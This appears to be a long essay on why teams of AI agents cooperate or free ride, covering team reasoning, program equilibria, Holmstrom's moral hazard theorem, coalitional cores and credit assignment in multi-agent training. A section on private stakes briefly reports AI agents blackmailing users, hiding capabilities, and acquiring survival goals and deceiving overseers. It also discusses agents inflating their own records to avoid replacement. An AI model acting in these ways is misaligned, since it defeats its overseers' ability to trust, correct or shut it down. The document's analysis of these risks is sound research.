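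A developer can partly influence *w* for a team of AI agents. Bacharach's notes suggest that a remark such as "Would you like to dance?" can prompt someone to see a joint activity where they had seen only their own options. A shared plan at the start of the day might do the same for software agents. But the plan may have little effect if each agent privately doubts that the others take it seriously.

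### Asking what everyone should do

Other routes to cooperation do without a team. In Kantian optimisation, an idea of the economist John Roemer, an agent picks the action that would be best if everyone picked it. Istrate (2020), in *Game-Theoretic Models of Moral and Other-Regarding Agents*, writes the value of an action *x* to agent *i* as

*u*ᵢ(*x*) = *π*ᵢ(*x*, everyone else also chooses *x*),

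where *π*ᵢ is the agent's ordinary payoff. In the compute dilemma the agent compares 3, from everyone cooperating, with 1, from everyone defecting, and cooperates.

The formula doesn't include what the others will actually do, so a Kantian agent cooperates at any value of *w*, even when the others are certain to defect. Jon Elster has called this magical thinking, because the agent acts as if its choice could bring about everyone else's. Istrate replies that people do reason this way, so the reasoning is worth understanding whether or not they should. This is a reasonable point about human behaviour, but it doesn't justify building agents that do so among defectors.

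The method also assumes that the same action is best for everyone. Istrate gives a counterexample from Douglas Hofstadter, in which each of 20 players may send in their name and someone wins a prize only if exactly one name arrives. Nobody wins if everyone sends a name or if no one does. The best common rule is to send one's name with probability 1/20, which gives about a 38% chance that anyone wins. A group that could agree on one sender beforehand would win every time. Most teamwork also requires members to do different things. Four agents building a program, for example, will fail if they all write documentation.

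Istrate tries to extend the idea to games where the players need different roles, partly by having them follow a common protocol that includes coin flips. He also proves that finding the best common randomised rule is NP-hard, even for two players in symmetric positions. This means roughly that no known method solves every large case efficiently. He concludes that a general version may be of only theoretical interest.

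### Reading the other agent's code

Software agents, unlike people, can make their choices depend on each other's code. Suppose A and B each submit a program that will play the compute dilemma for them, and each program can read the other's source code. A submits the program "cooperate if the other program is identical to this one, and otherwise defect". If B submits the same program, both cooperate and get 3. If B submits anything else, A's program defects and B gets at most 1. So neither gains by changing its program, and mutual cooperation is an equilibrium even though A and B each care only about their own payoff. Game theorists call this a program equilibrium.

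Demanding identical code is fragile, because one extra blank line would end the cooperation. A more flexible program searches for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate, and cooperates if it finds one. Each program's choice then depends on the other's, but a theorem of the logician Martin Löb shows that two such programs will cooperate. Let P be the statement that both programs cooperate. If P is provable, each program can find a proof and will cooperate, which makes P true. The programs' proof system can itself prove this. Löb's theorem says that a system that can prove "if P is provable, then P is true" can also prove P. So a proof of P exists, both programs find it, and both cooperate. Real programs have limited time to search, and Andrew Critch published a version of the theorem for bounded resources in 2019.

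All of this depends on the code being readable and on it being the code that actually runs. That may be realistic for a short script. But a language model's behaviour comes from billions of trained parameters, and we cannot currently prove from reading them what the model will do with a shared budget. An agent could also show one program and run another, unless someone both sides trust controls the machines.

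### Copies of one policy

The four agents may also be copies of one model, in which case each has some evidence about the others without reading anything. Suppose A cares only about its own payoff. Let *p* be the chance that B cooperates if A does, and *q* the chance that B cooperates if A defects. A can then expect

- 6*p* − 3 from cooperating
- 1 + 3*q* from defecting

If B is a perfect copy in an identical situation, *p* is 1 and *q* is 0, so A compares 3 with 1 and cooperates. The correlation need not be perfect. If B never cooperates when A defects, *p* only has to exceed 2/3.

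With a stranger, *p* and *q* are equal, because the stranger's choice has no connection with A's. If the stranger cooperates 90% of the time, A expects 2.4 from cooperating and 3.7 from defecting. This argument for cooperating depends on a difference between *p* and *q*, so it gives A no reason to cooperate with a stranger, however trustworthy. An agent that learned to cooperate by playing against copies of itself may therefore have learned behavior that fails, or gets it exploited, when it meets another company's model.

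Hofstadter tried to extend the argument to strangers. He suggested that if there is only one rational answer, all rational players will reach it, so each can treat their own conclusion as everyone's. He called this superrationality. It requires that the players reason alike, which seems doubtful in a game where about half of people cooperate and half defect.

Even between copies, the gap can be smaller than it looks. If a policy cooperates 70% of the time and each copy draws its action independently, a copy that knows the policy learns nothing about the other's action from its own.

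A deeper dispute is whether evidence of this kind should count. B's choice may already be settled by the time A chooses. Someone who thinks an agent should consider only what its action causes will say that A should defect, whatever its defection reveals about B. This dispute does not arise for a developer who chooses one policy for both agents, because that decision causes both choices. The developer can compare 3 with 1.

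### What the team should want

The third premise of team reasoning leaves the group payoff undefined, so critics can object that, with a suitable team goal, the theory can be used to justify any efficient outcome, meaning one where nobody can be made better off without making someone else worse off. For example, if the goal is a weighted average of A's and B's payoffs with more than six-sevenths of the weight on A, the best plan is for A to take extra compute while B keeps to its share and gets −3.

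Bacharach thought the team's goal had to be discovered by experiment. He expected it to favor any change that benefits some members and harms none, and to include principles of fairness where members know nothing else about each other. But he set no strict limit on what the goal could be. He thought identification with a group could explain why members of nationalist movements give their lives for the group, so he had to allow goals that leave some members much worse off.

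Sugden does impose a limit, because he wants a theory of cooperation for mutual benefit. He requires a joint plan to give every player more than that player can guarantee itself whatever the others do. In the compute dilemma, each agent can guarantee itself 1 by defecting, so the plan that favours A is unacceptable and the only acceptable plan is for both to cooperate.

For larger groups, Sugden also requires that every subgroup benefit from the participation of the rest, which rules out plans that include a free rider. For example, three drivers are stuck in a snowdrift, and each can dig or wait. Digging lowers their payoffs by 6 in total, split equally among those who dig, and each driver gains 4 if at least one of them digs. If two dig and one waits, the diggers get 1 each and the third driver gets 4. All three do better than the zero they could guarantee themselves, but the plan fails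 Sugden's condition because the diggers gain nothing from the third driver's part in it.

These limits weaken the theory's original advantage, which was that it could single out high in Hi-Lo. Both choosing low gives each player more than zero, so it qualifies as mutually beneficial, as does both choosing high. Sugden accepts this because he thinks much real cooperation means following conventions, such as who gives way on the road, that may well not be the best possible.

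Gold takes a more neutral view in *Team Reasoning*. The core theory leaves the team's goal open, and different versions define it for different purposes. Gold observes that versions built on mutual advantage give priority to the individual, since what each member would accept determines what the team may aim at. The objection is somewhat weaker for the company's agents because the company writes down the evening score. It is still uncertain whether the agents adopt that score as the team's goal or work out a goal of their own.

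### Which team to join

Team reasoning also assumes that members know which group "we" refers to. The testing agent could identify with all four agents, with itself and the database agent, with every copy of its model, or with the company and its staff. Each group might have a different best plan. Newton (2019) points out that one individual can belong to several agents at once, such as a firm and a household, and that people may not have common knowledge of which agents are acting.

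Bacharach argues that identifying with a team is a psychological process, triggered by features such as a visible common interest, and not a choice. Goals always belong to some agent, so there is no neutral standpoint from which to judge whether to be an "I" or a "we". Sugden leaves room for choice, since a person can see the team's point of view and still decline to endorse it. But he agrees that a person cannot make this choice by finding the best means to their goals, because they must first settle whose goals those are.

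The philosopher Susan Hurley disagreed with both. She held that people should work out which unit of agency would best achieve their goals and join it. Gold replies that this gives priority to people's individual goals, and that once groups can be agents too, it is unclear why those goals should decide the matter. Gold concludes that if joining a team is rational, it must meet a richer standard than choosing good means to given ends, and nobody has yet established one. The theory does support a conditional claim. Playing the best joint outcome can be rational for an agent that already identifies with the group, as Gold and Colman (2018) argue in *Team Reasoning and the Rational Choice of Payoff-Dominant Outcomes in Games*.

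### Why do one's part?

Even if the members agree on the team and its goal, and one of them has already done its part, the next member could still gain by defecting. Sugden's Trust Game is an example. A can hold or send. If A holds, both get 0. If A sends, B can return, which gives both 2, or keep, which gives A −1 and B 5. B sees A's choice before deciding, so it can't justify keeping by doubting that A will cooperate, but keeping would still earn it 3 more than returning.

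Bacharach thought it a matter of logic that if I believe we should carry out a certain combination of actions, I must also believe that I should carry out my part of it. Whether this leads B to return in the Trust Game depends on the team's goal. The payoffs add up to 4 whether B returns or keeps, so a team that cared only about the sum would have no reason to prefer returning. Under Sugden's standard, the team does have a reason, because keeping leaves A worse off than if A had held.

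In Sugden's view, A's choice to send is its part of a joint action and signals that A expects B to complete that action. If B has endorsed team reasoning, it now has the assurance it was waiting for and should return. Sugden doesn't claim that B would be irrational to keep, and he offers no argument that B has made a mistake if it has not endorsed team reasoning.

Gold accepts that not everyone will agree with Bacharach's logic, and defends team reasoning by comparing it with ordinary planning. Someone who decides in the morning to skip dessert has to follow through in the evening, when dessert is tempting. Decision theorists often treat the person at each moment as a separate chooser, so they must also explain why the evening self should do its part in the morning self's plan. Gold thinks any difficulty about team members also arises for these separate selves.

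The comparison seems right, but it shows only that the difficulty is common, since people often break resolutions. None of these replies would persuade an agent that sees the problem as an individual and has noticed the extra 3. This is one reason people also rely on contracts and repeated dealings.

### Evidence from people and from models

Cooperation in a dilemma is weak evidence of team reasoning, since the cooperators might be altruists or following a social norm. Researchers have therefore preferred coordination games, but people are so good at Hi-Lo that experimenters have to make it harder. Gold describes a design that names the options after flowers, calls the low-paying one "rose" and tells players that most people chose "rose" before. A small pilot of this kind by Bacharach and Gerardo Guerra gave modest support to team reasoning. Four later experiments added options or made the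 payoffs unequal, and compared team reasoning with a theory in which each player assumes the others reason one step less than they do. The results were mixed, and Gold thinks there are too few experiments to conclude much.

Softmax, a company that works on training AI agents to cooperate, provides a small example with language models. *Red Button, Blue Button* (Agarwal, 2026) discusses a poll that spread on Twitter, in which everyone presses a red or a blue button. If more than half press blue, everyone lives. Otherwise, only those who pressed red live. Pressing red is always safe, but people who press blue die unless more than half do the same.

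Agarwal compared models from the same families at different levels of reasoning effort. Models that answered quickly, or more like a helpful assistant, often leaned towards blue. Models that reasoned explicitly, or were heavily trained in formal problem-solving, more often settled on red, and often argued that red is at least as good as blue whatever others do. He does not consider the results conclusive, because models can play different characters and small changes in wording change their answers. The question was also hypothetical, with nothing at stake.

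A red answer also doesn't show that a model was reasoning as an individual, because team reasoners who want to save as many lives as possible might choose red too. Suppose 20% of people press blue whatever happens, 40% are team reasoners, and the rest press red. If the team reasoners press blue, 60% of the votes are blue and everyone lives, but if they press red, 20% of people die. Now suppose 20% still press blue whatever happens, but only 20% are team reasoners and 60% press red. If the team reasoners press blue, 40% of people die, and if they press red, 20% die. As in Bacharach's model, the best plan for the team depends on how many people are on the team.

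## Why members with private stakes depart from a shared objective

In the compute dilemma, an agent either keeps to its share or takes more. In most teamwork, members instead choose how much effort to put in, and the company may see only the finished program. A member can then do slightly less than its part without being identified. Economists call this moral hazard, an incentive problem that arises when an action is burdensome to whoever takes it and hard for others to observe. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) distinguishes it from adverse selection, where people don't know what kind of agent they are dealing with. The standard analysis of moral hazard in teams is Bengt Holmstrom's *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982).

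### Four members and one result

Suppose each of four members chooses an effort *e* of zero or more, and the team's output is the sum of the efforts. An effort of *e* lowers that member's own payoff by *e*²/2, in the same units as output, so each extra bit of effort lowers it by more than the last.

A small increase in effort from *e* adds 1 to output and *e* to cost per unit of extra effort. The group therefore does best when every member chooses *e* = 1. Output is then 4, total cost is 2, and the surplus is 2.

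If the members divide the output equally, a member who adds 1 to output gets back only 1/4, so it stops at an effort of 1/4. Output falls to 1, the costs add up to 0.125, and the surplus is 0.875. Each member nets about 0.22 when it could have had 0.5. A member that raised its effort to 1 alone would be worse off, because its pay would rise by 0.19 and its cost by 0.47.

These four members don't need a team. A member working alone would keep its whole output, choose an effort of 1 and net 0.5. Real teams exist because their members produce more together than apart, which also makes it hard to tell who produced what. The example leaves out the gain from working together to isolate the effect of sharing.

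### Why a cleverer division does not help

Holmstrom's theorem shows that the company cannot make efficient effort an equilibrium by changing how it divides output, as long as pay depends only on total output and the payments add up to exactly that total. This rules out unequal shares and shares that change when output passes a target. The proof assumes that output rises smoothly with each member's effort, that members care only about their pay and their own costs, and that the efficient plan has everyone working.

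Border (2004), in the lecture notes *Moral hazard in teams*, begins with a short argument that no rule for dividing a team's output exactly among its members can lead them all to choose efficient effort. A member will choose efficient effort only if it receives the full value of the last bit of output it adds. For all four members to receive that, total pay would have to rise by 4 for each extra unit of output, but under exact division it rises by only 1. Border calls this a fake proof because it covers only rules under which pay changes smoothly. A company might prefer a rule with a jump, such as a heavy fine for missing a target.

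The full proof also covers rules under which pay jumps. If output is 3.99 instead of 4, any of the four members could have cut its effort from 1 to 0.99 and saved 0.00995 in costs. To deter all of them, the rule must take at least 0.00995 from each, or about 0.04 in total. But output has fallen by only 0.01, and the rule has to pay out all of it, so total pay can fall by only 0.01. At least one member must therefore lose less than it would have saved by slacking.

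Members can still do some work under the theorem, and in the example they supply a quarter of the efficient effort. The theorem also depends on effort being hidden. If the company could measure each member's effort, it could pay each member exactly what that member produced. The payments would add up to the output, and everyone would choose the efficient effort of 1. Hao and colleagues describe balanced incentive schemes for language-model agents, in which payments between members sum to zero and still make the intended behaviour each member's best choice. Those payments depend on what each agent did, so they require more information than Holmstrom's rules use.

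### An outsider who keeps the difference

Holmstrom's remedy is to stop dividing the whole output among the members. In the example, the company could pay each member a bonus of 0.9 if output reaches 4 and nothing if it falls short. A member who slacks even slightly loses the whole bonus, so efficient effort is now an equilibrium. The bonuses add up to 3.6, and an outsider keeps the remaining 0.4, or the entire output if the team misses the target. Holmstrom took this to suggest that firms whose owners are partly separate from their workers have an advantage over partnerships, which divide the output among the people who produce it.

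The outsider, however, gains when the team fails. It gets 0.4 if output is 4 but 3.99 if output falls to 3.99, so it could profit by bribing one member to slack. In *The Moral Hazard of Budget-Breaking*, Eswaran and Kotwal (1984) suggest that this kind of moral hazard explains why such schemes are less common than active monitoring, even though they would save the cost of supervision.

The bonus also allows an equilibrium with a free rider. If three members each supply 4/3, at a cost of 0.89 each, output reaches 4 and the fourth collects 0.9 for doing nothing. The other three net only 0.01 each, but none of them gains by doing less, because output would fall below 4 and they would lose the bonus. Zero effort by everyone is also an equilibrium, because no one will produce 4 alone for a bonus of 0.9.

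The bonus works because each member knows it will lose the whole amount if it slacks even slightly. Luck weakens that incentive. If chance raises or lowers the output by up to 1, with every amount in between equally likely, more effort only improves the odds of a bonus, and a member whose teammates all supply 1 will supply just 0.45. Restoring efficient effort with the same target takes a bonus of 2 each. The outsider must then pay out 8 on a good evening, when the program is worth at most 5, and keep everything on a bad one.

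Holmstrom's result also assumes members who care only about their average pay. Rasmusen (1987), in *Moral Hazard in Risk-Averse Teams*, shows that the remedy does not generally work for members who dislike risk. But their dislike of risk makes a "massacre" contract possible, which punishes all but one member when output is low. The survivor can receive what the others lose, so the contract still divides the output exactly. If a lottery picks the survivor, members may work hard to avoid the lottery even if it would barely change their average pay. Such a contract would probably have little effect on an AI agent trained to maximise its average reward.

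Holmstrom's theorem is simpler to get around with AI agents because a training reward, unlike money, doesn't have to be funded. A developer can credit each of the four agents with the whole evening score, even though the rewards then add up to four times the output. Each agent gains 1 for every 1 it adds, so it chooses an effort of 1. Learning from this reward is noisy, since the other three agents also affect the score.

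The theorem still applies when members divide something scarce, such as money or computing time. A common reward also does not remove a member's other stakes. For example, if each unit of effort for the team lowers an agent's own task score by 0.2, and the agent cares equally about the team's score and its own, it will stop at an effort of 0.8.

### What loyalty costs the loyal

Members could also come to care about one another. Suppose each member gives a weight *t* to each of the other members' payoffs, where *t* = 0 means it cares only about itself and *t* = 1 means it cares about the others as much as itself. Adding 1 to output now brings a member its own quarter plus *t* times the other three quarters. It therefore chooses

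*e* = (1 + 3*t*)/4.

Full loyalty gives the efficient effort of 1. Loyalty of one-half gives an effort of 0.625 and a surplus of 1.72, which recovers three-quarters of the surplus lost when members are selfish. In the compute dilemma, partial loyalty was enough to sustain full cooperation. Here members can reduce their effort by any amount, so they slack somewhat unless they are fully loyal.

Problems arise when members differ. The table shows each member's net payoff, excluding any satisfaction that loyal members take in the others' success.

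| Members with *t* = 1 | Members with *t* = 0 | Each loyal member nets | Each disloyal member nets | Group surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 0.500 | – | 2.000 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.313 | 0.781 | 1.719 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.125 | 0.594 | 1.438 |
| 1 | 3 | −0.063 | 0.406 | 1.156 |
| 0 | 4 | – | 0.219 | 0.875 |

The group is best off when all four members are loyal, but a lone defector among three loyal members nets 0.781, more than anyone gets in the fully loyal team. The loyal members don't respond by working less, because each unit of their effort still adds 1 to output and they count the defector's gain as a gain.

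A member that becomes loyal loses 0.28 and brings the other three a total of 0.56, whatever the others do. Loyalty is therefore a prisoner's dilemma. Someone setting every member's weight would choose 1 for all of them, but a member setting its own weight for its own material benefit would choose 0. If the company then kept or copied the members that net the most, disloyalty could spread.

### A formal model of loyalty

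*Computational Foundations for Strategic Coopetition* (Yu and Pant, 2026) develops a more elaborate version of this idea. In this model too, members share output equally and each bears the burden of its own effort. Total effort has diminishing returns, and each member has a loyalty θ between 0 and 1. Loyalty leads a member to give weight to its teammates' payoffs, by default 0.8 × θ, and reduces the burden it feels from its own effort by a fraction of 0.3 × θ.

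The weight on teammates' payoffs plays the same role as *t*. The reduced burden is new, and it can push members too far. With both defaults, effort in the four-member example becomes

*e* = (1 + 2.4θ) / (4 × (1 − 0.3θ)).

This reaches the efficient level at θ = 5/6. At full loyalty, members supply 1.21 and the surplus drops to 1.91, counting the burden of effort at its original value. For people this may be harmless, because work that feels lighter is less of a burden to them. For language-model agents, Yu and Pant translate the reduced burden into larger budgets of tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes), or smaller penalties for computing spent on helping others. But the computing costs the company as much as before, so the extra effort is wasted.

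Yu and Pant's example of an AI team is five language-model agents building software together. An agent can free ride by reasoning less, withholding useful information, passing its work to others or approving code after a quick look. To counter this, they propose adding a weighted sum of the teammates' rewards to each agent's own reward. For agents that take instructions but receive no further training, they suggest stating in the prompt that most of the agent's reward depends on the team. This doesn't change any reward. It might change what a model does, but they ran no language models to test that.

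The paper predicts that loyalty would raise the effort of the agent in charge of architecture from 1.82 to 7.94. This does not follow from its equations, which determine the team's total effort, but the paper's formula treats that total as each member's effort. With the stated parameters and no ceiling on effort, selfish agents would each supply about 40 in a symmetric equilibrium. In a parallel example with six people, the paper evaluates 3.5 to the power 3.33 as 0.62, when it is about 65. Divided among six members, that is nearly 11 each, above the model's ceiling of 10, so even selfish members would already be working at maximum effort.

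The qualitative result still holds. In a team of equally loyal members, more loyalty means more effort until they reach the ceiling. Mixed teams do worse than the paper suggests, because in this model cost rises in proportion to effort and everyone's effort is interchangeable. The most loyal member should therefore work up to its ceiling before the next most loyal does anything.

Such lopsided teams exist. Yu and Pant cite research on the Apache web server, a volunteer software project in which the top 15 contributors made over 80% of the code changes. They also test their model against the project's history and report that its predicted effort ranks four periods in the same order as the historical record. This is weak support, since there are only four data points and the loyalty scores are based on accounts of the same project.

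### What an AI agent has at stake

Effort tires human workers and takes up their free time. Generating tokens costs the company money but doesn't in itself make the model worse off. Yu and Pant assume that each agent is worse off when it uses more computing, which is true only if something like a quota or a training penalty for long answers makes it so. An AI agent's private stakes therefore depend heavily on how people trained it and what they told it to do.

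The most obvious private stake is a score for the agent's own task. If the company scores the database agent on its code as well as on the finished program, an hour spent helping the testing agent does nothing to raise its code score.

A limited token budget can discourage effort even without a separate score, because tokens an agent spends on a teammate's problem are no longer available for its own. Suppose looking up a fact uses tokens worth 1 to an agent and brings the team a benefit of 3. The lookup is worthwhile for the team, but an agent with a quarter share gets back only 0.75 and skips it. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* applies this break-even condition to teams of language models, varying an agent's share of the return while leaving the way it obtains information unchanged. This is a sensible way to separate free riding from incompetence, because a larger share will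 not enable an agent to find a fact it was unable to find before.

The company may not know how hard an agent tried even if it can count the tokens the agent used. *Contracting for LLM Delegation* (2026) studies an agent that secretly chooses both which model to run and how many tokens to spend. Extra tokens help less and less, so beyond some point the agent does better by switching to a more capable and more expensive model. The paper considers payment rules that pay in proportion to results and finds the best one for a client who sees neither choice. It assumes that a correct answer exists and that checking against it costs nothing. The testing agent's work may come close to meeting these assumptions, but documentation has no correct answer to check against.

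An agent's instructions from its user can be a private stake too. *Teaming Up with AI* (2026) notes that an AI gets its goals from several, sometimes contradictory, sources, and that AI agents have pursued other goals against their users' interests, in some cases through blackmail or by hiding their capabilities. An agent that is loyal to its user can also act against the group's interests. Suppose the database agent belongs to a contractor who has told it to keep certain code private. If it withholds that code from the testing agent, it lets the team down but does what the contractor asked, so departing from a shared objective is not always a fault.

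Continued operation is the most disputed stake. Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026), in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, consider a supervisor agent that hands out subtasks and combines the answers. The other agents see information the supervisor lacks. This is harmless if their incentives match the supervisor's, because they will then report truthfully. But Rauba and colleagues point to evidence that language-model agents can acquire goals such as survival and deceive people or other agents to pursue them. They call the resulting gap between what the supervisor intended and what the system does "agency loss".

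An agent with almost any goal can do more for that goal while it is running, so it has a reason to keep running even if it doesn't fear shutdown. If the company replaces the agent with the weakest individual record each week, each agent has a reason to make its own record look good, whatever else it wants. But how much this matters may depend on what the agent takes itself to be. Models that Hao and Ho trained to identify with their goal were far more willing to give way to an identical copy than those trained to identify with the running process.

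### When sub-groups leave together

A Nash equilibrium only rules out gains from deviating alone. Members can also deviate together, and sometimes the loyal members have the best reason to. Three loyal members net 0.313 each with a defector in the team, but would net 0.5 each without it. Separating is better even for members who care about the defector as much as themselves, because it brings the total for all four back up to 2. The defector, once on its own, keeps everything it makes and so works at full effort.

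Cooperative game theory studies what groups can achieve when their members make agreements. It assigns every possible sub-group a value, the amount its members can secure without the rest. *Stability in Coalitional Games* (Endriss, 2025) sets out the main test of whether the whole group will stay together, called the core, which Donald Gillies introduced in 1959. A division of the whole group's value is in the core if every sub-group receives at least what it could secure by itself.

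Some groups have no such division. In one of Endriss's examples, three members can produce nothing alone, but can produce these amounts together:

- A and B: 7
- A and C: 6
- B and C: 5
- all three: 8

To keep each pair from leaving, A and B must receive at least 7 between them, A and C at least 6, and B and C at least 5. These amounts add up to 18 and count each member twice, so the three must receive at least 9 in total. They produce only 8, so every division leaves some pair with less than it could make on its own.

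Suppose they divide the 8 as 4 for A, 3 for B and 1 for C. No member gains by leaving alone, since each would get nothing. But A and C receive 5 between them and could make 6 as a pair, so they leave and take 4.5 and 1.5. B now has nothing, so it offers C an even split of the 5 they can make together, which gives C 2.5. That leaves A with nothing, so A offers B 3 of the 7 they can make together and keeps 4. C then offers to join them in return for the extra 1 it would add. The division is again 4, 3 and 1, and A and C again have a reason to leave.

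The three together still produce more than any pair, so a member that cared about the total would never leave. The core is empty because C adds 6 when it joins A alone but only 1 when it joins A and B. If the three could produce 10, a division of 4, 3 and 3 would satisfy every pair. Lloyd Shapley proved in 1971 that the core is never empty if each member adds at least as much to a larger group as to any smaller group within it.

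Olga Bondareva and Shapley separately found a more general test in the 1960s. The core is non-empty exactly when members cannot produce more by dividing their time among sub-groups than by all working together full-time. Here, if each of the three pairs works together half the time, every member is fully occupied and the pairs produce (7 + 6 + 5)/2 = 9. The whole group working together full-time produces 8, so the core is empty.

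A division in the core may be far from fair. Suppose the company releases a program, worth 1 in total, only if the testing agent and at least one other agent approve it. The other agents can produce nothing without the testing agent, but it needs only one of them, no matter which, so the only division in the core gives the testing agent everything. If instead any two of three agents could approve the release, none would have a veto and the core would be empty.

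These results assume that members can pass value to one another and that a sub-group can keep its own agreement. AI agents may be able to transfer computing time, but usually cannot transfer a task score. The company can also forbid them to leave the team. Still, two agents can favour each other without leaving, as some did in Huang and colleagues' experiments.

In the four-member example, suppose two members are fully loyal to each other but indifferent to the other two, who are loyal to everyone. Each member of the pair supplies an effort of 1/2 and nets 0.625, while the other two net 0.25 each. If the pair's loyalty broke down and each cared only about its own share, they would net 0.594 each and the loyal members would net 0.125 each. Everyone would be worse off because a member who cares only about its own share has less reason to work than one who also counts a partner's.

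## Training agents on a team reward

If every agent's training reward is the whole evening score and nothing else is at stake for them, none of them gains by free riding. They may still never learn to do their jobs, because the score is one number that combines the effects of everything all the agents did and doesn't show which actions helped. Working out which actions helped is called the credit assignment problem.

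Suppose a team has 100 members and its score is the sum of their contributions. Each contribution varies randomly from day to day with a variance of 1, independently of the others, so the team score has a variance of 100. One member tries a new method that raises its contribution by an average of 0.5 a day. To tell the two methods apart with reasonable confidence, the difference between their averages should be about twice its standard error. That takes 32 days with each method if the member can see its own contribution, but 3,200 days with each if it can see only the team score.

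The number of samples needed thus grows in proportion to team size. The problem can be worse in practice because the other 99 members are also learning, and the score drifts as their behaviour changes. Every member is rewarded only for a high team score, so this failure is separate from the incentive problem in Holmstrom's theorem.

### Lazy agents

Noise slows every member's learning, but a shared score can also stop one member from learning at all. Suppose the database agent writes decent code while the interface agent is a beginner. Nine in ten of the interface agent's attempts produce nothing useful and break some of the database agent's code, which lowers the evening score by 2. One in ten produces a good screen and raises the score by 5. The interface agent's attempts therefore lower the score by 1.3 on average, while doing nothing leaves it unchanged. Training on the team score teaches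 the interface agent to do nothing, perhaps long before it has made enough good screens to learn from.

Sunehag and colleagues (2018) called this the lazy agent problem. If the company scored the interface agent only on its own screens, an average attempt would be worth 0.5 and the agent would keep trying. A lazy agent is different from a free rider, although they look alike from outside. A free rider would work harder if it received more of the result, but a lazy agent already receives all of it.

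### Rewarding the difference a member makes

David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer proposed an early remedy in 2001. Each member's reward is the team score minus the score the team would have had if that member had done some default action, such as nothing:

difference reward = *G*(everyone's actions) − *G*(the same actions, with this member's replaced by the default),

where *G* is the team score. Suppose the company's four agents score 12 one evening, and the company reruns the day four times with a different agent idle each time.

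| Agent | Team score | Score with this agent idle | Difference reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database | 12 | 5 | 7 |
| Interface | 12 | 8 | 4 |
| Testing | 12 | 9 | 3 |
| Documentation | 12 | 14 | −2 |

With a shared reward, the documentation agent would get 12 for a day when it used up computing time the others needed, but its difference reward for that day is −2.

The score with a member idle does not depend on what that member actually did, so any change in its behaviour that raises its difference reward raises the team score by the same amount. The member therefore cannot gain at the team's expense. The method also removes noise when contributions simply add up, because the other members' luck affects both scores equally and cancels. A member of the 100-strong team then again needs only 32 days.

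The drawback is that the developer has to know what the score would have been with each agent idle. A developer can rerun a simulated game, but rerunning a working day once per agent is rarely practical. The rewards can also be odd when agents duplicate each other's work. If two agents find the same bug, neither is rewarded, because the score would have been no lower if only one had found it, even though the team needed one of them to find it.

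Foerster and colleagues (2018) avoided the reruns by training a critic to predict the team score from everyone's actions. Holding the other agents' actions fixed, they compared the predicted score for the action an agent took with a counterfactual baseline, the average predicted score across all the actions it could have taken, weighted by how likely it was to take each one. Suppose the critic predicts a score of 8 if the testing agent tests the database and 4 if it tests the interface, and the agent picks the database a quarter of the time. The baseline is then 5, so testing the database earns +3 and testing the interface earns −1.

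Another family of methods, value factorisation, splits the predicted team score into a part for each member. Sunehag and colleagues made the parts add up to the total, so that each member could choose the action with the highest value in its own part. This can fail when one member's best action depends on what another does, as in Hi-Lo. No sum of two separate parts can produce that game's payoffs, though the closest sum still favours high for both members. But suppose the team loses 3, instead of getting nothing, when A chooses high and B chooses low. If all four combinations are equally common in the data, the closest sum now favours low for A and high for B, so the team gets nothing, although it would get 2 if both chose high.

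Rashid and colleagues (2018) loosened the requirement. In their method, the team's value must never fall when a member's own value rises, but it need not be a sum. The method covers more tasks but still can't represent Hi-Lo.

### Plain training catches up

These credit-assignment methods turned out to be less necessary than researchers had thought. *Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Schroeder de Witt and colleagues (2020) and Yu and colleagues (2022) on teams playing the video game StarCraft, a common benchmark for this research. Both studies used proximal policy optimisation, a policy-gradient method. Policy-gradient methods make actions more likely when better-than-expected results follow them, and proximal policy optimisation also limits how far each update can move the policy. Agents trained this way on the team reward alone performed as well as agents trained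 with credit-assignment methods.

One likely reason is that the members shared their weights. If 100 members with the same weights do the same kind of work, those weights get 100 lessons a day. Each lesson is as noisy as before, but the errors are largely independent, so averaging them brings the variance back from 100 to about 1. The team learns about as fast per day as one agent scored alone, though each day uses 100 times as much computing. Sharing weights helps less when members do different jobs, because what works for the testing agent may be of little use to the documentation agent.

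Developers of language models have mostly been more cautious. The Kimi team, for example, trained the agent that assigns work in its K2.5 system and froze the others, because it found credit among the agents ambiguous and joint training unstable. Other developers estimate each agent's contribution, sometimes by predicting what the outcome would have been without that agent.

### Nine agents and one advantage

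Zarov and colleagues, at the company General Reasoning, tried the simple approach on Avalon-M1-Mini, a language model with 120 billion parameters. The model plays every role in a small organisation. A CEO agent reads the task, makes a plan and hires up to eight specialists, such as a data engineer or a quantitative analyst. All the agents run on the same weights, so they differ only in their instructions and in what they have read so far. They share files and a message board, and each can read its teammates' full working records.

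The reward for a run is everything the organisation earns before a deadline. Training compares this reward with the average of 16 attempts at the same task and applies the result, called the advantage, to every token any agent wrote. In a successful run, training therefore reinforces a specialist that wasted five hours as strongly as the one that did the work. Apart from small penalties for faulty tool calls and some filtering of garbled output, it treats all the agents' tokens the same.

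This can work because useful actions turn up more often in good runs than in bad ones, and the effects of other actions average out. This averaging requires many runs, and late in training a single update could use as many as 14,400. Zarov and colleagues say it is unclear whether the approach would scale to hundreds of agents.

The developers trained the model for 200 steps on 147 sets of tasks, including software projects, financial simulations and games. A fifth of the runs used one agent, and the rest used an organisation. The deadline started at two hours and rose to just over five. Without a deadline, a team would get no more reward than a slow single agent that reached the same result. Organisations also lost reward if they hired fewer specialists than their budget allowed, so the model's readiness to hire comes partly from a penalty its developers chose.

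#### Against one agent with the same compute

During training, the average score on 16 held-out benchmarks, taken across single agents and organisations of three sizes, rose from 46.3% to 51.8%. After training, the organisation with up to eight hires beat a single copy of the same model on 12 of the 16 benchmarks, and its average score across all 16 was 3.6 points higher.

The organisation usually writes several times as many tokens as a single agent, so this comparison favours it. Zarov and colleagues therefore added two more comparisons. In one, a single agent could not submit its answer until it had written as many tokens as the organisation. In the other, eight agents worked in isolation and another copy of the model picked one of their answers. The table gives some of the scores, in percent.

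| Benchmark | One agent | Organisation, up to 8 hires | One agent, same tokens | Eight isolated agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olympiad proofs (IMO-ProofBench) | 23.8 | 39.0 | 38.8 | 34.8 |
| Professional work (JobBench) | 21.4 | 37.0 | 33.0 | 25.2 |
| Deep research (DRACO) | 50.5 | 57.4 | 56.0 | 50.4 |
| Finding obscure facts (BrowseComp) | 19.3 | 28.0 | 20.7 | 35.8 |
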